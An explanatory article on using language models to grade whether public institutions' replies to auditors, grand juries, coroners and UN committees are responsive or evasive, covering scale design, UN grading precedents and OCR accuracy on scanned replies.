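# Using language models to grade institutional replies to oversight findings

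## Oversight findings, official replies and what a grader does

Public institutions answer to many oversight bodies. Auditors check how agencies spend money, inspectors general investigate their own departments, coroners look into violent or unexplained deaths, and United Nations expert committees examine whether states comply with human rights treaties. These bodies publish *findings*, which are statements that something is wrong or inadequate, and usually attach *recommendations*, the actions they want taken. The criticized institution, the *respondent*, must then send a written *reply*, and somebody should judge whether the reply addresses the criticism.

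Most oversight bodies cannot force a respondent to act, so they rely on publicity. A definite reply helps them because once a sheriff has promised a figure by a certain date, a reporter or next year's auditors can check for it. In an invented example, a county watchdog recommends, "By 30 June the Sheriff should publish monthly jail occupancy figures." The Sheriff's Department replies, "The Department values transparency and continues to evaluate its reporting practices." The reply is polite and roughly on the subject, but nobody could tell from it whether the Department will publish the figures, when it would do so, or what stands in the way if it won't.

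A careful reader sees this at once, but there are too many replies and too few careful readers, so people have begun to propose using language models. A language model is a program, trained on a very large body of text, that produces text in response to written instructions; ChatGPT and Claude are familiar examples. A *grader* is a language model, together with its instructions and the software around it, that assigns a grade to a reply. Its main task is to tell a *responsive* reply, which addresses the substance of the finding, from an *evasive* one, which does not. A refusal can be responsive, as it would have been if the Department had written that its records system cannot produce monthly counts before next year.

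### California's civil grand juries

Every California county must draw a civil grand jury at least once a year, according to *SB 1100* (2026), the California Assembly Committee on Judiciary's analysis of a bill about archiving. The jurors are local residents who investigate local government, from the county jail to the school districts, and file a report with the superior court. Under *Penal Code section 933*, as published by Public.Law, the governing body of an agency, such as a city council or the county's board of supervisors, then has 90 days to reply, and an elected county official, such as a sheriff, has 60. Both address their replies to the court's presiding judge.

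California also prescribes the form of the answers, in the section that appears as Public.Law's *Penal Code section 933.05*. A respondent may agree with a finding, or may disagree wholly or partly, in which case it must specify the part it disputes and explain why. To a recommendation it may give one of four answers:

- It has implemented the recommendation. It must summarise what it did.
- It has not yet done so but will. It must give a timeframe.
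- The matter needs further analysis. It must explain why, describe the scope of the study, and set a time for discussing the matter, no more than six months after the jury published its report.
- It will not implement the recommendation, because the recommendation is not warranted or not reasonable. It must explain.

A reply that contains these elements achieves *formal compliance*. The invented Sheriff's reply does not, because it chooses none of the four answers. Its phrase about continuing to evaluate resembles the third answer but gives no scope or date. The Department could repair the reply by writing, "This recommendation requires further analysis; staff will study options for public reporting and present them to the Sheriff within six months." That sentence would supply nearly everything on the list without committing anyone to an occupancy figure.

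Checking a reply for the required elements is therefore different from checking its substance, as grand jurors have long known. Around the end of 2016, Jerry Lewi, a trainer for the state association of grand jurors, described four levels of monitoring in Lake County News' *Lake County Grand Jury follows up on annual report responses*. The first is whether the reply meets the legal requirements. The second, where a grader would work, is whether the respondent understood the report and answered it, or was evasive. The third is implementation, whether the respondent has carried out the action, and the fourth is whether the report had any effect. Lewi said most juries were doing the first and about ten in the state were getting into implementation, but few were dealing with the second, responsiveness.

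The law does not require juries to check replies at any level. The Civil Grand Jurors' Association of California (CGJA, 2026) tells jurors that a "response compliance report" is optional and covers only the deadline and the required wording. A jury must open a new investigation to find out whether a respondent carried out a recommendation.

The Tuolumne County Civil Grand Jury reviewed 52 replies in its *Response Compliance Report of the 2024-2025 Civil Grand Jury Reports* (2026). All of them had arrived on time, but the jurors still recorded 24 compliance findings against the county's Board of Supervisors. The Board had answered one finding by saying that the County disagreed, without giving a reason. It had promised a public information program without giving a date. It had also said that it could not plan how to pay for deferred maintenance until it had an updated capital plan, but gave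 no date for that plan.

The jurors also made mistakes. When the Board partially agreed with a finding about its personnel software, they faulted it for omitting a timeframe, citing a rule that applies to recommendations. For partial agreement, section 933.05 requires the Board to specify the part it disputes and explain why. Anyone who tests a grader against human judgements will encounter errors like this one.

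The Tuolumne jurors also said they were not commenting on the merit of the responses. In the same season, a jury in El Dorado County did judge the substance of a reply. Although the Board of Supervisors there had pledged to hire a chief information officer by January 2026, the jurors called its reply "facially compliant but substantively inadequate", according to the Tahoe Daily Tribune's *Broken hiring promises by Board of Supervisors*.

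### Coroners' reports in England and Wales

Coroners in England and Wales work under looser rules for replies and have even less power over them. A coroner must send a Prevention of Future Deaths report if an investigation reveals a risk of further deaths and the coroner believes that somebody should act on it. The report goes to a person or organisation with the power to act, such as a hospital trust, prison, council or ministry, which has 56 days to reply in writing. According to the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *FAQs*, the reply must describe action the recipient has taken, set out proposed action with a timetable, or explain why it proposes none.

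In the jail example, a grader can check the reply against a definite request to publish monthly figures by 30 June. A coroner's report contains no such request, because the coroner raises concerns and is not allowed to recommend specific actions. Suppose a coroner is concerned that nurses could not see a patient's allergy record, and the hospital replies that it has retrained its nurses. The reply names an action and may give a date, but a reader needs some knowledge of hospitals to judge whether training can remedy a fault in the records.

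In California the next jury can write back, and the Tuolumne jurors demanded a further reply to each of their 24 findings. Under the judiciary's guidance, a coroner's role ends once the report has gone out, so the coroner cannot write back, and does not assess the adequacy of the reply, enforce action or penalise a poor answer. Community Living's *Reducing risks of further deaths* states that "no one has the job of checking responses".

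Twice a year, the judiciary publishes a list of recipients who sent no reply. For replies due between 13 December 2025 and 14 June 2026, the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Non-responses to Prevention of Future Death (PFD) reports* (2026) has entries for three coroners' reports. Coroners issued 654 reports in 2025, according to *Coroners statistics 2025*. These figures can't be used to calculate a non-response rate, because they cover different periods and entries are removed when late replies arrive. Still, failing to reply at all looks uncommon. A recipient can stay off the list by sending a reply of any quality.

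### Why people want to automate the reading

The usual reason for grading replies with a language model is volume. The Orange County Grand Jury's *Unfinished Business* (2017) counted the answers called for by twelve of the previous year's jury reports, and found 901 to findings and 1,053 to recommendations. Two of the reports, on drones and on asbestos in schools, accounted for two-thirds of the total because one went to 36 respondents and the other to 27. At five minutes an answer, a single juror would need about four working weeks to read them all once.

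The jury counted 101 respondents, counting each body once for every report that named it. Of these, 15% were late and needed a reminder. Four had still not replied when the jury published, despite one or two reminder letters each. Of the 97 that replied, 20% had sent replies so "vague and/or incomplete" that the jury had to ask for more.

That last figure counts missing answers as well as vague ones, so it isn't a rate of evasion. It treats each respondent's answers, about twenty on average, as one unit, so a single gap might have put a respondent into the 20%. The figure could also miss evasion, because the jury was asking for whatever the Penal Code required, and an answer with the right wording and no content could have passed.

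Orange County in 2017 is also not typical of California now. The Marin County Civil Grand Jury (2025) found that all 38 agencies required to reply to the previous jury had met their legal obligations. The Fresno County Civil Grand Jury recorded in its *Continuity and Response Report* (2026) that every required reply had come in. Replies seem to be punctual in the counties that have reported lately. But those juries checked receipt and legal form, so their results don't show how many of the replies were evasive.

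A second reason is that jurors serve for one year and tend to publish at the end of it, so replies often reach people who took no part in the investigation. A promise to act in two years falls to an even later jury. The Orange County jurors counted 128 "will be implemented" or "requires further analysis" answers that were still open, and warned that such answers easily drop out of public view. They also noted that six earlier reports by juries in the same county had urged better tracking. The Sonoma County Civil Grand Jury (2026) reviewed replies to reports from as far back as 2018–19. A grader with stored instructions could apply the same rule every year, which is hard for successive groups of volunteers to do.

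A grand jury can subpoena witnesses, but it cannot make anyone carry out its recommendations. A grader does not change that. It could make it easier to identify empty replies publicly, but this helps only if the people who hear about them care.

A grader would have saved Tuolumne's jurors little work, because they had a manageable 52 replies to read and the hard part was finding out what the county had done since. The case for a grader is much stronger for someone who wants to compare replies across the state. Ungovr's *Grand Jury Reports*, a searchable archive, holds more than 12,000 reports from all 58 counties, with over 100,000 recommendations that its software has extracted, and no group of volunteers is going to read the replies to all of those.

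Some oversight bodies have people check the replies. Malaysia's Auditor General, Wan Suraya, chairs a committee that reviews replies to audit recommendations and checks that they are genuine before they go on a public dashboard, as The Sun reported in *Auditor General* (2025). A national audit office has the permanent staff to do this, but a coroner, whose role has ended by the time the reply arrives, has neither the staff nor the authority.

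### What a grader does

Someone pairs each recommendation with the reply to it and converts both to plain text. Software then sends the pair to a language model with instructions in ordinary language that explain the task and the *scale*, meaning the available grades and the rule for assigning each. The scale need not be new, since some UN treaty bodies already give states' replies letter grades. The model returns a grade and a few sentences of reasons. The software saves these, and a person reviews all of the results, a sample, or only the replies with bad grades.

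For the jail example, suppose the scale has two grades, responsive and evasive. The instructions might define a reply as responsive if it makes clear whether the respondent will follow the recommendation, and evasive otherwise, whatever its tone. They might add that a refusal with a reason is responsive, and require the model to copy out the words that support its grade. A sensible output would be "evasive", the quoted phrase "continues to evaluate its reporting practices", and a note that the respondent neither agrees nor refuses to publish the figures and gives no date.

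The quotation makes the result easy to check, because a reviewer can quickly compare a dozen words with the original. The reasons deserve more caution, because the model generates them like the rest of its output and can give a fluent explanation for a wrong grade.

A grader also works only with the text it receives. In Tuolumne, the previous jury had recommended that the Board of Supervisors obtain a report on insurance coverage for county buildings, and the Board replied that it had implemented the recommendation. A grader could fault the reply for lacking the summary of action that section 933.05 requires, or could equally accept it as clear and relevant. The jurors asked for a copy of the insurance report and learned that none existed and that the county had no plan to request one, which a grader could not have discovered from the reply.

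### What is in use and what is proposed

The nearest official tool belongs to the Health Resources and Services Administration (HRSA), which distributes health funding within the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS). Organisations that spend large sums of federal money must undergo a yearly "Single Audit", and HRSA has to resolve the findings that concern its funds. Covid relief payments greatly increased the number of these audits. *AI Audit Resolution Assistant*, an entry in HHS's inventory of AI uses, describes the tool, which HRSA began developing in 2024. The tool stores audit documents in a searchable database, retrieves relevant passages and passes them to a language model. The model summarises findings and recommendations, answers auditors' questions in a chat window, and helps draft the management decision letters that HRSA uses to formally close findings.

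HHS does not list grading replies among the model's outputs, although a letter that closes a finding presumably depends on someone's view of what the audited organisation said it would do. HHS states that HRSA evaluated the outputs using public data from the Federal Audit Clearinghouse, which holds Single Audits, but it gives no results. It measures success by the number of audits assigned to each auditor, so an assistant that helped people close findings carelessly would score very well.

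*Pulling Back the Curtain on LLMs & Policing Data* (2025), from the nonprofit Human Rights Data Analysis Group, describes a project on California police records that comes closer to judging whether an institution has given a full answer. A 2018 state law entitles the public to certain records of police misconduct and use of force. A coalition of journalists, researchers and advocates sent requests to nearly 700 agencies, some of which delayed or sent only part of what they held. Language models helped the group identify releases that were probably incomplete. One key method was to compare the documents with state databases of deaths in custody, use of force and civilian complaints. If a database listed an incident that the release did not mention, records were missing.

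That method needs an independent list of what the answer should contain, and for a reply to a recommendation there is seldom one apart from the recommendation itself. HRDAG also did not report how often its flags for incomplete releases were right. Its approach to testing does apply to grading replies, however. People annotated samples of the original documents, and HRDAG compared the models' output with those annotations and revised the models until they met a high standard. It put precision (how often a label is correct when the model applies it) ahead of recall (how many of the true cases the model catches) because it considered wrong labels especially harmful. An oversight body that planned to publish a list of evasive respondents would have good reason to do the same. If it only wanted to decide which replies its staff should read first, it might prefer to catch more cases and accept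 some false alarms.

*SARA* (2026), a Microsoft Word add-in for auditors of company reports, is built much like a grader. The European Union's rules on sustainability reporting contain roughly 1,700 requirements. For each one that applies, SARA finds the relevant passages in a company's report and predicts whether the company has met the requirement. The auditor can overrule any verdict. This task is nearly the same as grading replies to recommendations, except that the company is making a routine disclosure and has no particular accusation to sidestep.

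Software for grand juries has so far mostly dealt with their own reports rather than the replies. Grand Jury Labs' *Grand Jury Gavelly* is a working tool, based on Claude, that checks a jury's draft report before publication and flags problems such as a recommendation that names no responding agency. Grand Jury Labs has also outlined the *CGJ Response Tool*, a reply template with a draft checker for respondents, but it is still a concept.

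As of December 2026, no known published test has compared a language model's grades of replies to audit findings with those of human auditors. Existing measurements come from related tasks, such as grading politicians' answers in interviews and executives' answers on earnings calls. People in those settings mostly improvise, whereas a county department has 60 or 90 days to write its reply and can have a lawyer review the draft. Its evasions may therefore be harder to detect, even for a grader that does well on interviews.

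## Deciding what the grade measures and writing the scale

When people say an institution "complied" with an oversight body, they may mean that its reply arrived, that the reply is formally compliant, that the reply is responsive, or that the institution has implemented the recommendation. Whoever writes the grader's instructions has to choose among these meanings, because the same reply can pass on some and fail on others.

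Suppose the Sheriff's Department sends its "further analysis" reply, promising a study of public reporting within six months of the jury's report, and adds an explanation that several divisions hold the relevant records. The reply is now lawful under section 933.05. But a careful reader could fairly call it evasive, because it never mentions occupancy figures and its reason would fit almost any recommendation about records.

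Suppose instead that the Department refuses, saying the recommendation is unreasonable because its records system is limited. Nobody will see any figures by 30 June, but the jurors can check the claim about the records system and suggest that next year's jury ask again.

Whether an institution replies, and what it says, may not reflect what it has done. The Department might publish the figures in May and forget to write back, or it might claim to have done something it hasn't, as Tuolumne's Board of Supervisors did with its insurance report. Reading the reply can establish only formal compliance and responsiveness. A log of incoming post will show whether the reply arrived, but checking implementation requires outside evidence.

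### The UN Human Rights Committee's letter grades

The UN Human Rights Committee, a body of independent experts that monitors the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, has graded governments' replies for more than a decade. After examining a country's record, it selects a few urgent recommendations and asks the government to report back on them. A member who serves as special rapporteur reads the reply and any submissions from campaign groups, then proposes grades for the other members to debate. The current scale appears in the Committee's *Report on follow-up to the concluding observations of the Human Rights Committee* (2024).

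| Grade | Heading | When the Committee gives it |
|---|---|---|
| A | Reply/action largely satisfactory | The state has given evidence of "significant action taken towards the implementation of the recommendation" |
| B | Reply/action partially satisfactory | The state has taken steps, but "additional information or action remains necessary" |
| C | Reply/action not satisfactory | The state has replied, but what it reports is beside the point or falls short of carrying out the recommendation |
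| D | No cooperation with the Committee | The state has sent no follow-up report, even after reminders |
| E | (none) | The state's information or measures "are contrary to or reflect rejection of the recommendation" |

This scale combines several of the four questions. D depends on whether the state replied, and A on what it has done. C covers both irrelevant replies and fully relevant ones that report no useful action. E covers refusals, however well the state explains them. Anyone who reads the letters as a ranking will place a state that openly refuses below one that ignored every reminder.

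That may suit the Committee, which wants to know whether a government is acting on its recommendations. ISHR's *Follow-up and Grading System*, a guide for campaigners, describes a 2015 case in which the Committee had asked Indonesia to limit the death penalty to the most serious crimes. Indonesia replied that it counted drug offences among these because they threatened the country, and it went on executing people for them. The Committee gave it an E. The grade is easy to defend as a judgement on Indonesia's conduct, but it would be a poor description of the reply, which directly addressed the recommendation.

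### Where the members disagreed

The records of the Committee's meetings show experienced people struggling to apply a scale, which makes them useful to anyone writing one. The UN Human Rights Committee's *Report on follow-up to the concluding observations of the Human Rights Committee* (2017) sets out the older version of the scale, with eight grades, that members were using in 2015. That version divided B into substantive action (B1) and initial action (B2). C1 was for a response whose actions did not implement the recommendation, C2 for a response that was not relevant to it, and E for measures contrary to it.

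At a UN Human Rights Committee meeting in July 2015, Konstantine Vardzelashvili argued that grades should reflect what a state had done, not the quality of its information (*Summary record of the 3183rd meeting*, 2015). Sir Nigel Rodley said that a state's silence does not prove that things have got worse, and that the Committee should consider whether it was evaluating form or substance. Yuval Shany wanted the Committee to decide exactly what it was evaluating before deciding how to evaluate it. The chair answered that the Committee had an established system and should apply it despite its imperfections.

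The Committee then discussed Hong Kong, which required migrant domestic workers to live in their employers' homes. The Committee had asked whether Hong Kong planned to repeal the rule, and Hong Kong had indicated that it did not. Sarah Cleveland, the special rapporteur, proposed a C1. Shany wanted an E, because refusing is different from failing to provide information. Olivier de Frouville thought the Committee should keep E for steps backwards, and warned that states might otherwise become more guarded in their answers. Rodley suggested a new grade, C3, for refusals. Anja Seibert-Fohr proposed a C2, arguing that Hong Kong had said nothing new and relevant. CCPR Centre's *Follow-up to Concluding Observations* gives the outcome as C2, so a plain answer to the Committee's question was put in the category for irrelevant replies. In late 2016 the Committee gave Macao an E for similarly refusing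 to take steps towards universal suffrage.

Replies that only promise to consider something were also hard to grade. In November 2015 Cleveland proposed a C1 for Tajikistan because it had said only that a recommendation was under consideration, and the Committee agreed, according to the UN Human Rights Committee's *Summary record of the 3223rd meeting* (2015). About a year later the Committee gave Angola a B2 for replying that it was studying a proposal to change the status of its ombudsman. Angola's reply was a little more specific, which may explain the difference. Both replies resemble California's "requires further analysis", and a definition that mentions only "initial action" leaves open whether studying a problem counts.

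At its October and November 2016 session, the UN Human Rights Committee decided to revise its criteria. It put rejection into E and merged C1 with C2 rather than adopting a C3. This seems to have made refusals easier to grade. According to the Committee's *Summary record of the 3591st meeting* (2019), members gave Denmark an E in March 2019 because it clearly had no intention of amending its law on confiscating asylum seekers' assets. Duncan Muhumuza wanted another E for Denmark's use of solitary confinement on minors, but the grade stayed at C after Shany replied that E was only for rejecting a recommendation or taking a contrary position, and that Denmark was moving in the right direction, if slowly.

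The line between B and C remained hard to draw, usually because a state had done part of what the Committee asked. In October 2018 Mauro Politi, then the special rapporteur, proposed a C for Montenegro's reply on accountability for past human rights violations. Margo Waterval thought its partial measures deserved a B. According to the UN Human Rights Committee's *Summary record of the 3549th meeting* (2018), the members settled on a B for prosecuting war crimes and a C for everything else. They considered splitting the grade for another Montenegrin reply, on minorities and displaced people, but gave it a single C, partly because they could not tell which steps Montenegro had taken since the recommendation. At the same meeting Politi opposed a B for South Korea's reply on public assembly, partly because it would be "too encouraging". A grader's instructions should exclude such reasons, which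 concern the message a grade sends.

An A does not mean that a state has fully implemented a recommendation, either. At the 2019 meeting Marcia Kran, Politi's successor, proposed a B for Sweden's reply on racism and hate speech. The chair agreed, because the Committee still wanted more information and the definition of A does not mention requests for more information. Shany answered that an A required "significant action" but not necessarily full implementation, and that the fight against racism was an ongoing struggle in any case. Sweden received an A.

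Denmark's reply on migrants awaiting deportation raised a different problem, because the Committee had made two requests in one subparagraph, to shorten their detention and to improve its conditions. Kran proposed a C for the length of detention and a B for the conditions. Shany objected that giving one subparagraph two grades would make the report too difficult to use, and the members settled on a single B with a note that it referred to conditions. Kran advised against putting separate issues in the same paragraph in future. An oversight body that inherits compound recommendations can get the same benefit by splitting them before passing them to the grader.

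A language model given the same short definitions would face the same ambiguities. It would return a letter grade in every case, and readers could not tell from the letter alone whether the definitions also supported a different grade. The instructions therefore need a rule for each disputed boundary, including whether a study counts as action and the date from which the respondent's actions count.

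### How many levels to use

People usually agree more when they have fewer levels to choose from. Ma, Lin and Yang (2026) first tried grading evasion on five levels for *EvasionBench*, a dataset of company executives' answers to analysts' questions. In their pilot, agreement between annotators was below 0.5 on Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement. With three levels (direct, intermediate and fully evasive), it was about 0.83.

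The difference is large, but the paper reports it in a single sentence and does not give the number of answers in the pilot. Ma and colleagues also refined their definitions as they went, so clearer definitions may explain some of the improvement.

Some of the rise in agreement after merging levels may also be arithmetic. Suppose two reviewers grade 20 replies on five levels and choose the same level for 11 of them. If six of their nine disagreements are between levels that are later merged, they will match on 17, although neither has changed their mind about any reply. Kappa partly corrects for this, since chance matches also become more common with fewer levels, but it cannot show whether the lost distinction was worth keeping.

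When the UN Committee merged grades C1 and C2 into a single C, it lost a useful distinction, at least for anyone interested in the replies themselves. The members had often struggled to tell the two grades apart. Cleveland once remarked that there was little difference between them, and another rapporteur said that both could sometimes fit the same situation. But as defined, C1 was for relevant replies that reported too little action and C2 was for irrelevant replies, which is close to the distinction that a grader of responsiveness has to make. A reader who now sees a C has to go back to the text to find out which kind of reply it was.

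Ma and colleagues decided against merging their scale down to two levels because that would hide the difference between a partial answer and a complete deflection. But when two annotators labelled the same 100 answers, 10 of their 11 disagreements involved the middle level. For replies to oversight findings, three levels of responsiveness seem a sensible start, with a person reading every reply graded at the middle level. An oversight body has little reason to add a fourth level unless it would treat the replies at that level differently.

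### One overall grade or a checklist

Changing the number of levels will not help if the lowest one mixes refusal with evasion. *EvasionBench* includes both explicit refusals and answers that ignore the question in its "fully evasive" level. That grouping is reasonable for an analyst who wanted a sales figure, since neither response provides one. It would mislead in a count of replies by county departments, because a department that refused ten recommendations and explained each decision would look the same as one that dodged all ten. It would also give departments a reason to prefer vagueness, as de Frouville feared the UN's E grade would.

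The UN Committee against Torture avoids some of this by giving two grades. Under its *Guidelines for follow-up to concluding observations* (2015), the committee's rapporteur scores the information in a reply from 3, for a thorough response that relates directly to the recommendation, down to 0. Implementation gets a separate letter grade. A state that openly refused a recommendation and explained why at length could receive a 3 for information and a C, meaning not implemented. A D is for replies that contain too little information to assess implementation, and a grader that is given only the reply would often need a similar option.

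On the Committee against Torture's scale, a reply that "fails to address the recommendations" scores 1, while a state that "has not addressed" them scores 0, and it is hard to see how anyone could apply that difference consistently. In the letter grades for implementation, a state that refuses also gets the same C as one that has done nothing.

A checklist divides the judgement further. The grader answers yes or no to a few narrow questions about the reply:

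- Does it name an action?
- Does it give a date for that action?
- Does it dispute a stated part of the finding?
- Does it give a reason for its position?

A reviewer can check each answer against a phrase in the reply, and two reviewers who disagree can see which item they answered differently. Combining the answers is harder. Adding up the yeses gives bad results because the items suit different kinds of reply. The Department's refusal would score one out of four, for giving a reason. It names no action or date, but a refusal shouldn't be expected to. The "further analysis" reply would score three, since a study is an action and the reply gives a date and a reason. A straightforward promise to publish the figures from 30 June would score only two, because it needs no reason and gives none.

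A better rule starts with the respondent's position and then applies only the items that fit it. If the respondent accepts the recommendation, the reply should name the action the oversight body asked for and give a date. If the respondent refuses, the reply should give a reason specific to the recommendation. If the respondent has not decided, the reply should say what the respondent still needs to find out and when it will decide. A reply that leaves the position unclear is evasive, whatever else it contains. Replies to findings need a similar rule, under which the respondent either agrees or says which part it disputes and why.

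The software should store the institution's position separately from the grade for responsiveness. An oversight body can then distinguish "refuses, responsive" from "unclear, evasive" and count refusals without treating them as evasions.

An overall grade still has some advantages. A checklist may pass a reply whose named action would not fix the problem, as with the hospital that retrained its nurses when the fault was in its records. Someone judging the whole reply is more likely to notice. Members of the Human Rights Committee disagreed on a similar choice. Cleveland said that grades would be meaningless unless the Committee assessed each element of a reply separately, while Rodley later suggested that it consider a single overall assessment instead. No known published test has compared the two methods on replies to oversight findings. Until one does, a cautious designer could have the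 grader use both and send any replies with conflicting results to a person.

### The jail example on three scales

The table below shows how the statute, the UN letter grades and the checklist would apply to four possible replies from the Sheriff's Department. The letter grades in the table are an interpretation of the Committee's wording, because the Committee grades states and has never seen replies like these.

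| The Department's reply | Section 933.05 | UN letter | Checklist, adding up yeses | Checklist, starting from the position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It "continues to evaluate its reporting practices" | Not compliant | C | 0 of 4 | Unclear, evasive |
| The matter "requires further analysis"; staff will present options within six months | Compliant | B or C | 3 of 4 | Undecided, evasive |
| It will not publish the figures, because its records system cannot produce them before next year | Compliant | E | 1 of 4 | Refuses, responsive |
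| It will publish monthly figures from 30 June | Compliant | B or C | 2 of 4 | Accepts, responsive |

The three methods agree only on the first reply. The refusal satisfies the statute and the position-based checklist but receives an E on the UN's scale, because E means the respondent rejected the recommendation, however well they explained why.

The promise to publish is the best answer a jury could hope for at this stage, but it would get at most a B on the UN scale, which rewards steps a state has already taken. The Committee's newer procedure has given states up to two years to take those steps, whereas the Sheriff has to reply within 60 days. An oversight body that used the UN's letter grades for early replies would mark respondents down for not having acted yet.

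The "further analysis" reply is the hardest to grade. The statute permits it, the UN precedents for Angola and Tajikistan conflict, and the simple count of yeses ranks it first. The position-based checklist rates it as evasive because the Department has not said what it needs to find out about publishing occupancy figures. The Department could make the reply responsive, while remaining undecided, by adding one sentence: "We do not yet know whether our system counts inmates held for other counties, and will decide about monthly publication once we do, by 1 March."

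## Getting accurate text from scanned replies and matching it to the findings

A grader applies its scale to text, but many respondents print a letter, sign it and scan it, so the public gets a picture of the reply. Software has to turn the picture into words and work out which words answer which finding. The job has five steps:

1. Obtain the file.
2. Read the text on each page.
3. Split the letter into separate replies.
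4. Attach each reply to the number of its finding or recommendation.
5. Record which findings and recommendations got no reply.

A mistake at any of these steps can change a grade. Suppose the Sheriff's Department writes that it "will not publish monthly occupancy figures" and the software drops the word "not". The grader will then grade a refusal as a promise, even though it correctly graded the text it received.

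### Two kinds of reading software

Some PDFs already contain the letter's text because the respondent saved them straight from a word processor. Others contain only images of the pages. Coroners' reports are often like this, so Osian, Dutta and colleagues (2025), in *Automating Thematic Review of Prevention of Future Deaths Reports*, used a vision model to read them. A PDF can also contain a hidden layer of text from an old, poor scan, so a program shouldn't treat any text it finds as accurate by default.

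Optical character recognition (OCR) software turns an image of a page into text. Older systems, such as Tesseract and docTR, locate the lines of print and recognise the characters in them. Vision-language models, which accept images as well as text, generate a transcription using both the image and the language patterns they learned in training.

Character-based systems tend to make obvious errors, such as "Departrnent" for "Department". A vision-language model may instead output a different, correctly spelled word that fits the sentence, and a reader would have to check the scan to notice. Errors in numbers are hard to spot with either kind of system, because a date such as "7 March" looks plausible even if the scan says "1 March".

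Lee, Ak and colleagues (2026), in *Do VLMs Read or Rewrite?*, measured how often OCR systems replace the text on a page with something more plausible. They altered about 5% of the characters in ordinary web text and produced 1,455 perfectly legible pages in English, Chinese and Korean. A faithful system should copy "prbolem" as "prbolem". On the English pages, the alterations raised the share of wrong words by less than 0.8 percentage points for the two character-based systems, Tesseract and docTR, but by up to 6.9 points for general-purpose vision-language models. olmOCR-2, a vision-language model trained for OCR, restored the original word in 59% of its errors on scrambled English words. Tesseract and docTR never did this. Neither did Gemini-3-Flash, so not all vision-language models have this fault.

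Restoring "problem" would do no harm in a county's letter, but the same tendency could affect a word that decides the grade, such as "not" or "R12". Lee and colleagues didn't test either, because they altered only words of four letters or more and left numbers alone. In their experiment, when some words on a page were scrambled, one model also made about seven times as many errors on the untouched words as it had on a clean page.

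A second test used 150 real product-compliance documents containing ten-character product codes, which are closer to reference numbers. Some systems first transcribed the page and then passed the text to a language model, which picked out the codes. Others used a single vision-language model for both steps. On a measure that penalises both missed and invented codes, the two-stage systems had a median score of 93.5%, against 68.6% for the single models. The comparison isn't quite fair, since the two-stage systems all used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to pick out the codes while most of the single models were small, so some of the gap may come from finding the codes rather than reading them.

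On bad scans, the older software loses its advantage. Gardella, Mariño and colleagues (2026), in *When Low CER is Not Enough*, tested 18 system configurations on 175 pages of mostly typewritten documents from Uruguay's military dictatorship, scanned from microfilm. On the median page, docTR got 25% of the words wrong and Tesseract 30%, while the best vision-language model got 5% wrong. But vision-language models also added names to lists of people, even where the list was clear, and replaced one person or country with another. Many of the models filled illegible patches with plausible words, although the researchers had told them to mark unreadable text with a special label. The paper gives examples of these inventions but doesn't count them, so readers can't tell how many to expect on a typical page. Karamolegkou, Angleraud and colleagues (2026), in *Reading or Guessing?*, found that vision-language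 models produced similarly unsupported text when reading printed editions in Ancient Greek and Arabic.

For a recently printed and scanned letter, a character-based system such as Tesseract is a reasonable first choice. It got only 0.3% of words wrong on Lee and colleagues' unaltered English pages, and many of its mistakes should be visible. On a faded photocopy, it may recover too little text to grade. A vision-language model would then recover much more, but the words that matter would need to be checked.

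### Ticked boxes, handwriting and crossings-out

California law gives respondents four possible answers to a recommendation, which suits a checkbox form. Mendocino County's grand jury sends out such a form, according to Grand Jury Labs. On these forms, the difference between "will be implemented" and "will not be implemented" can be one small mark.

*Unchecked and Overlooked* (Turski, Chiliński and Borchmann, 2025) tested a range of vision-language models on 579 questions about ticked boxes in 88 public documents. The best model scored 83.2 out of 100 and GPT-4o scored 66.7, while people scored 97.5. Some models attached a tick to the neighbouring label, some listed every option as chosen, and others ignored the boxes and answered from the surrounding text. The last error would be a particular problem here, because if a respondent ticks "will be implemented" and then complains at length about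 the cost, a model could easily read the reply as a refusal.

Training a model on one particular form can fix the problem. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a test on 1,000 insurance forms, GPT-4.1 read 93% of ordinary text fields correctly but only 48% of boxes and similar either-or fields. A much smaller model, trained on the form in question, got 99% of those either-or fields right. Training doesn't always work, though, since an even smaller model, also trained for the task, got only 16%. A county that uses the same form every year could copy this approach, but someone collecting replies from all 58 counties would have too many layouts to train on.

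These models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may well do better, but the forms will stay difficult. *RealDocBench* (2026), a benchmark built from real documents in regulated industries, includes hand-drawn ticks, two parallel columns of boxes for different parties, and a printed "Check if none" box that systems commonly mistake for the relevant one.

Handwriting causes trouble even when most of a page is typed. In *Automating Transparency Mechanisms in the Judicial System Using LLMs* (Shastri, Jain and colleagues, 2024), GPT-4 Turbo read the OCR text of 105 Massachusetts eviction files. It identified the settlement type correctly 89% of the time but did worse on agreements with messier handwriting, where the parties had crossed out terms and ticked boxes. It was right only 69% of the time about whether the court had issued an order to evict. The answer was often in a margin note,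 but the question also required some legal knowledge.

A crossed-out word is worse than an illegible one, because OCR usually keeps the word and loses the line through it. *When Good OCR Is Not Enough* (Sun, wangdexian and colleagues, 2026) shows a contract in which someone had crossed out "ninety (90)" days and written in sixty. The OCR text gave both numbers side by side, and the language model's output attributed the confusion to careless drafting. In a grand jury reply, a clerk might cross out "not" by hand in "will not be implemented". The OCR text would then be grammatical but state the opposite of the respondent's position.

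A clerk's "received" stamp can hide part of a sentence. It can also add a date that isn't part of the reply, and a grader checking for a timetable might accept that date as one.

### Why a low error rate can mislead

Researchers usually report OCR accuracy as a *word error rate*. They compare the software's output with a correct transcription and count the words it substituted (S), deleted (D) and inserted (I). They then divide by the number of words in the correct transcription (N):

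WER = (S + D + I) / N

The *character error rate*, or CER, is the same calculation with characters in place of words. Both treat every error as equally bad.

Word error rate, the usual measure of OCR accuracy, doesn't account for how much an error changes the meaning of a reply. Suppose one OCR system misspells "Department" six times in a 300-word reply, for an error rate of 2%. A second system makes only one error, but it drops the "not" from "will not be implemented". Its error rate is 0.33%, one-sixth of the first system's, although its error reverses the meaning of the reply.

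Some newer benchmarks separate serious errors from trivial ones. *ParseBench-2* (2026) treats a flipped tick box, a value attached to the wrong label, and a value invented for a blank field as critical errors. But flipping one box on a sample form still lowers the form's score only from 100 to 90.

Averaging over pages also hides how the errors are distributed. In Gardella and colleagues' tests, the vision-language model with the lowest median character error rate per page had a median of 1.7% but a mean of 11.2%. It read most pages almost perfectly and lost much of the text on a few. The same system can look excellent or mediocre depending on which figure a supplier quotes, and neither figure shows which respondents' letters were on the badly read pages.

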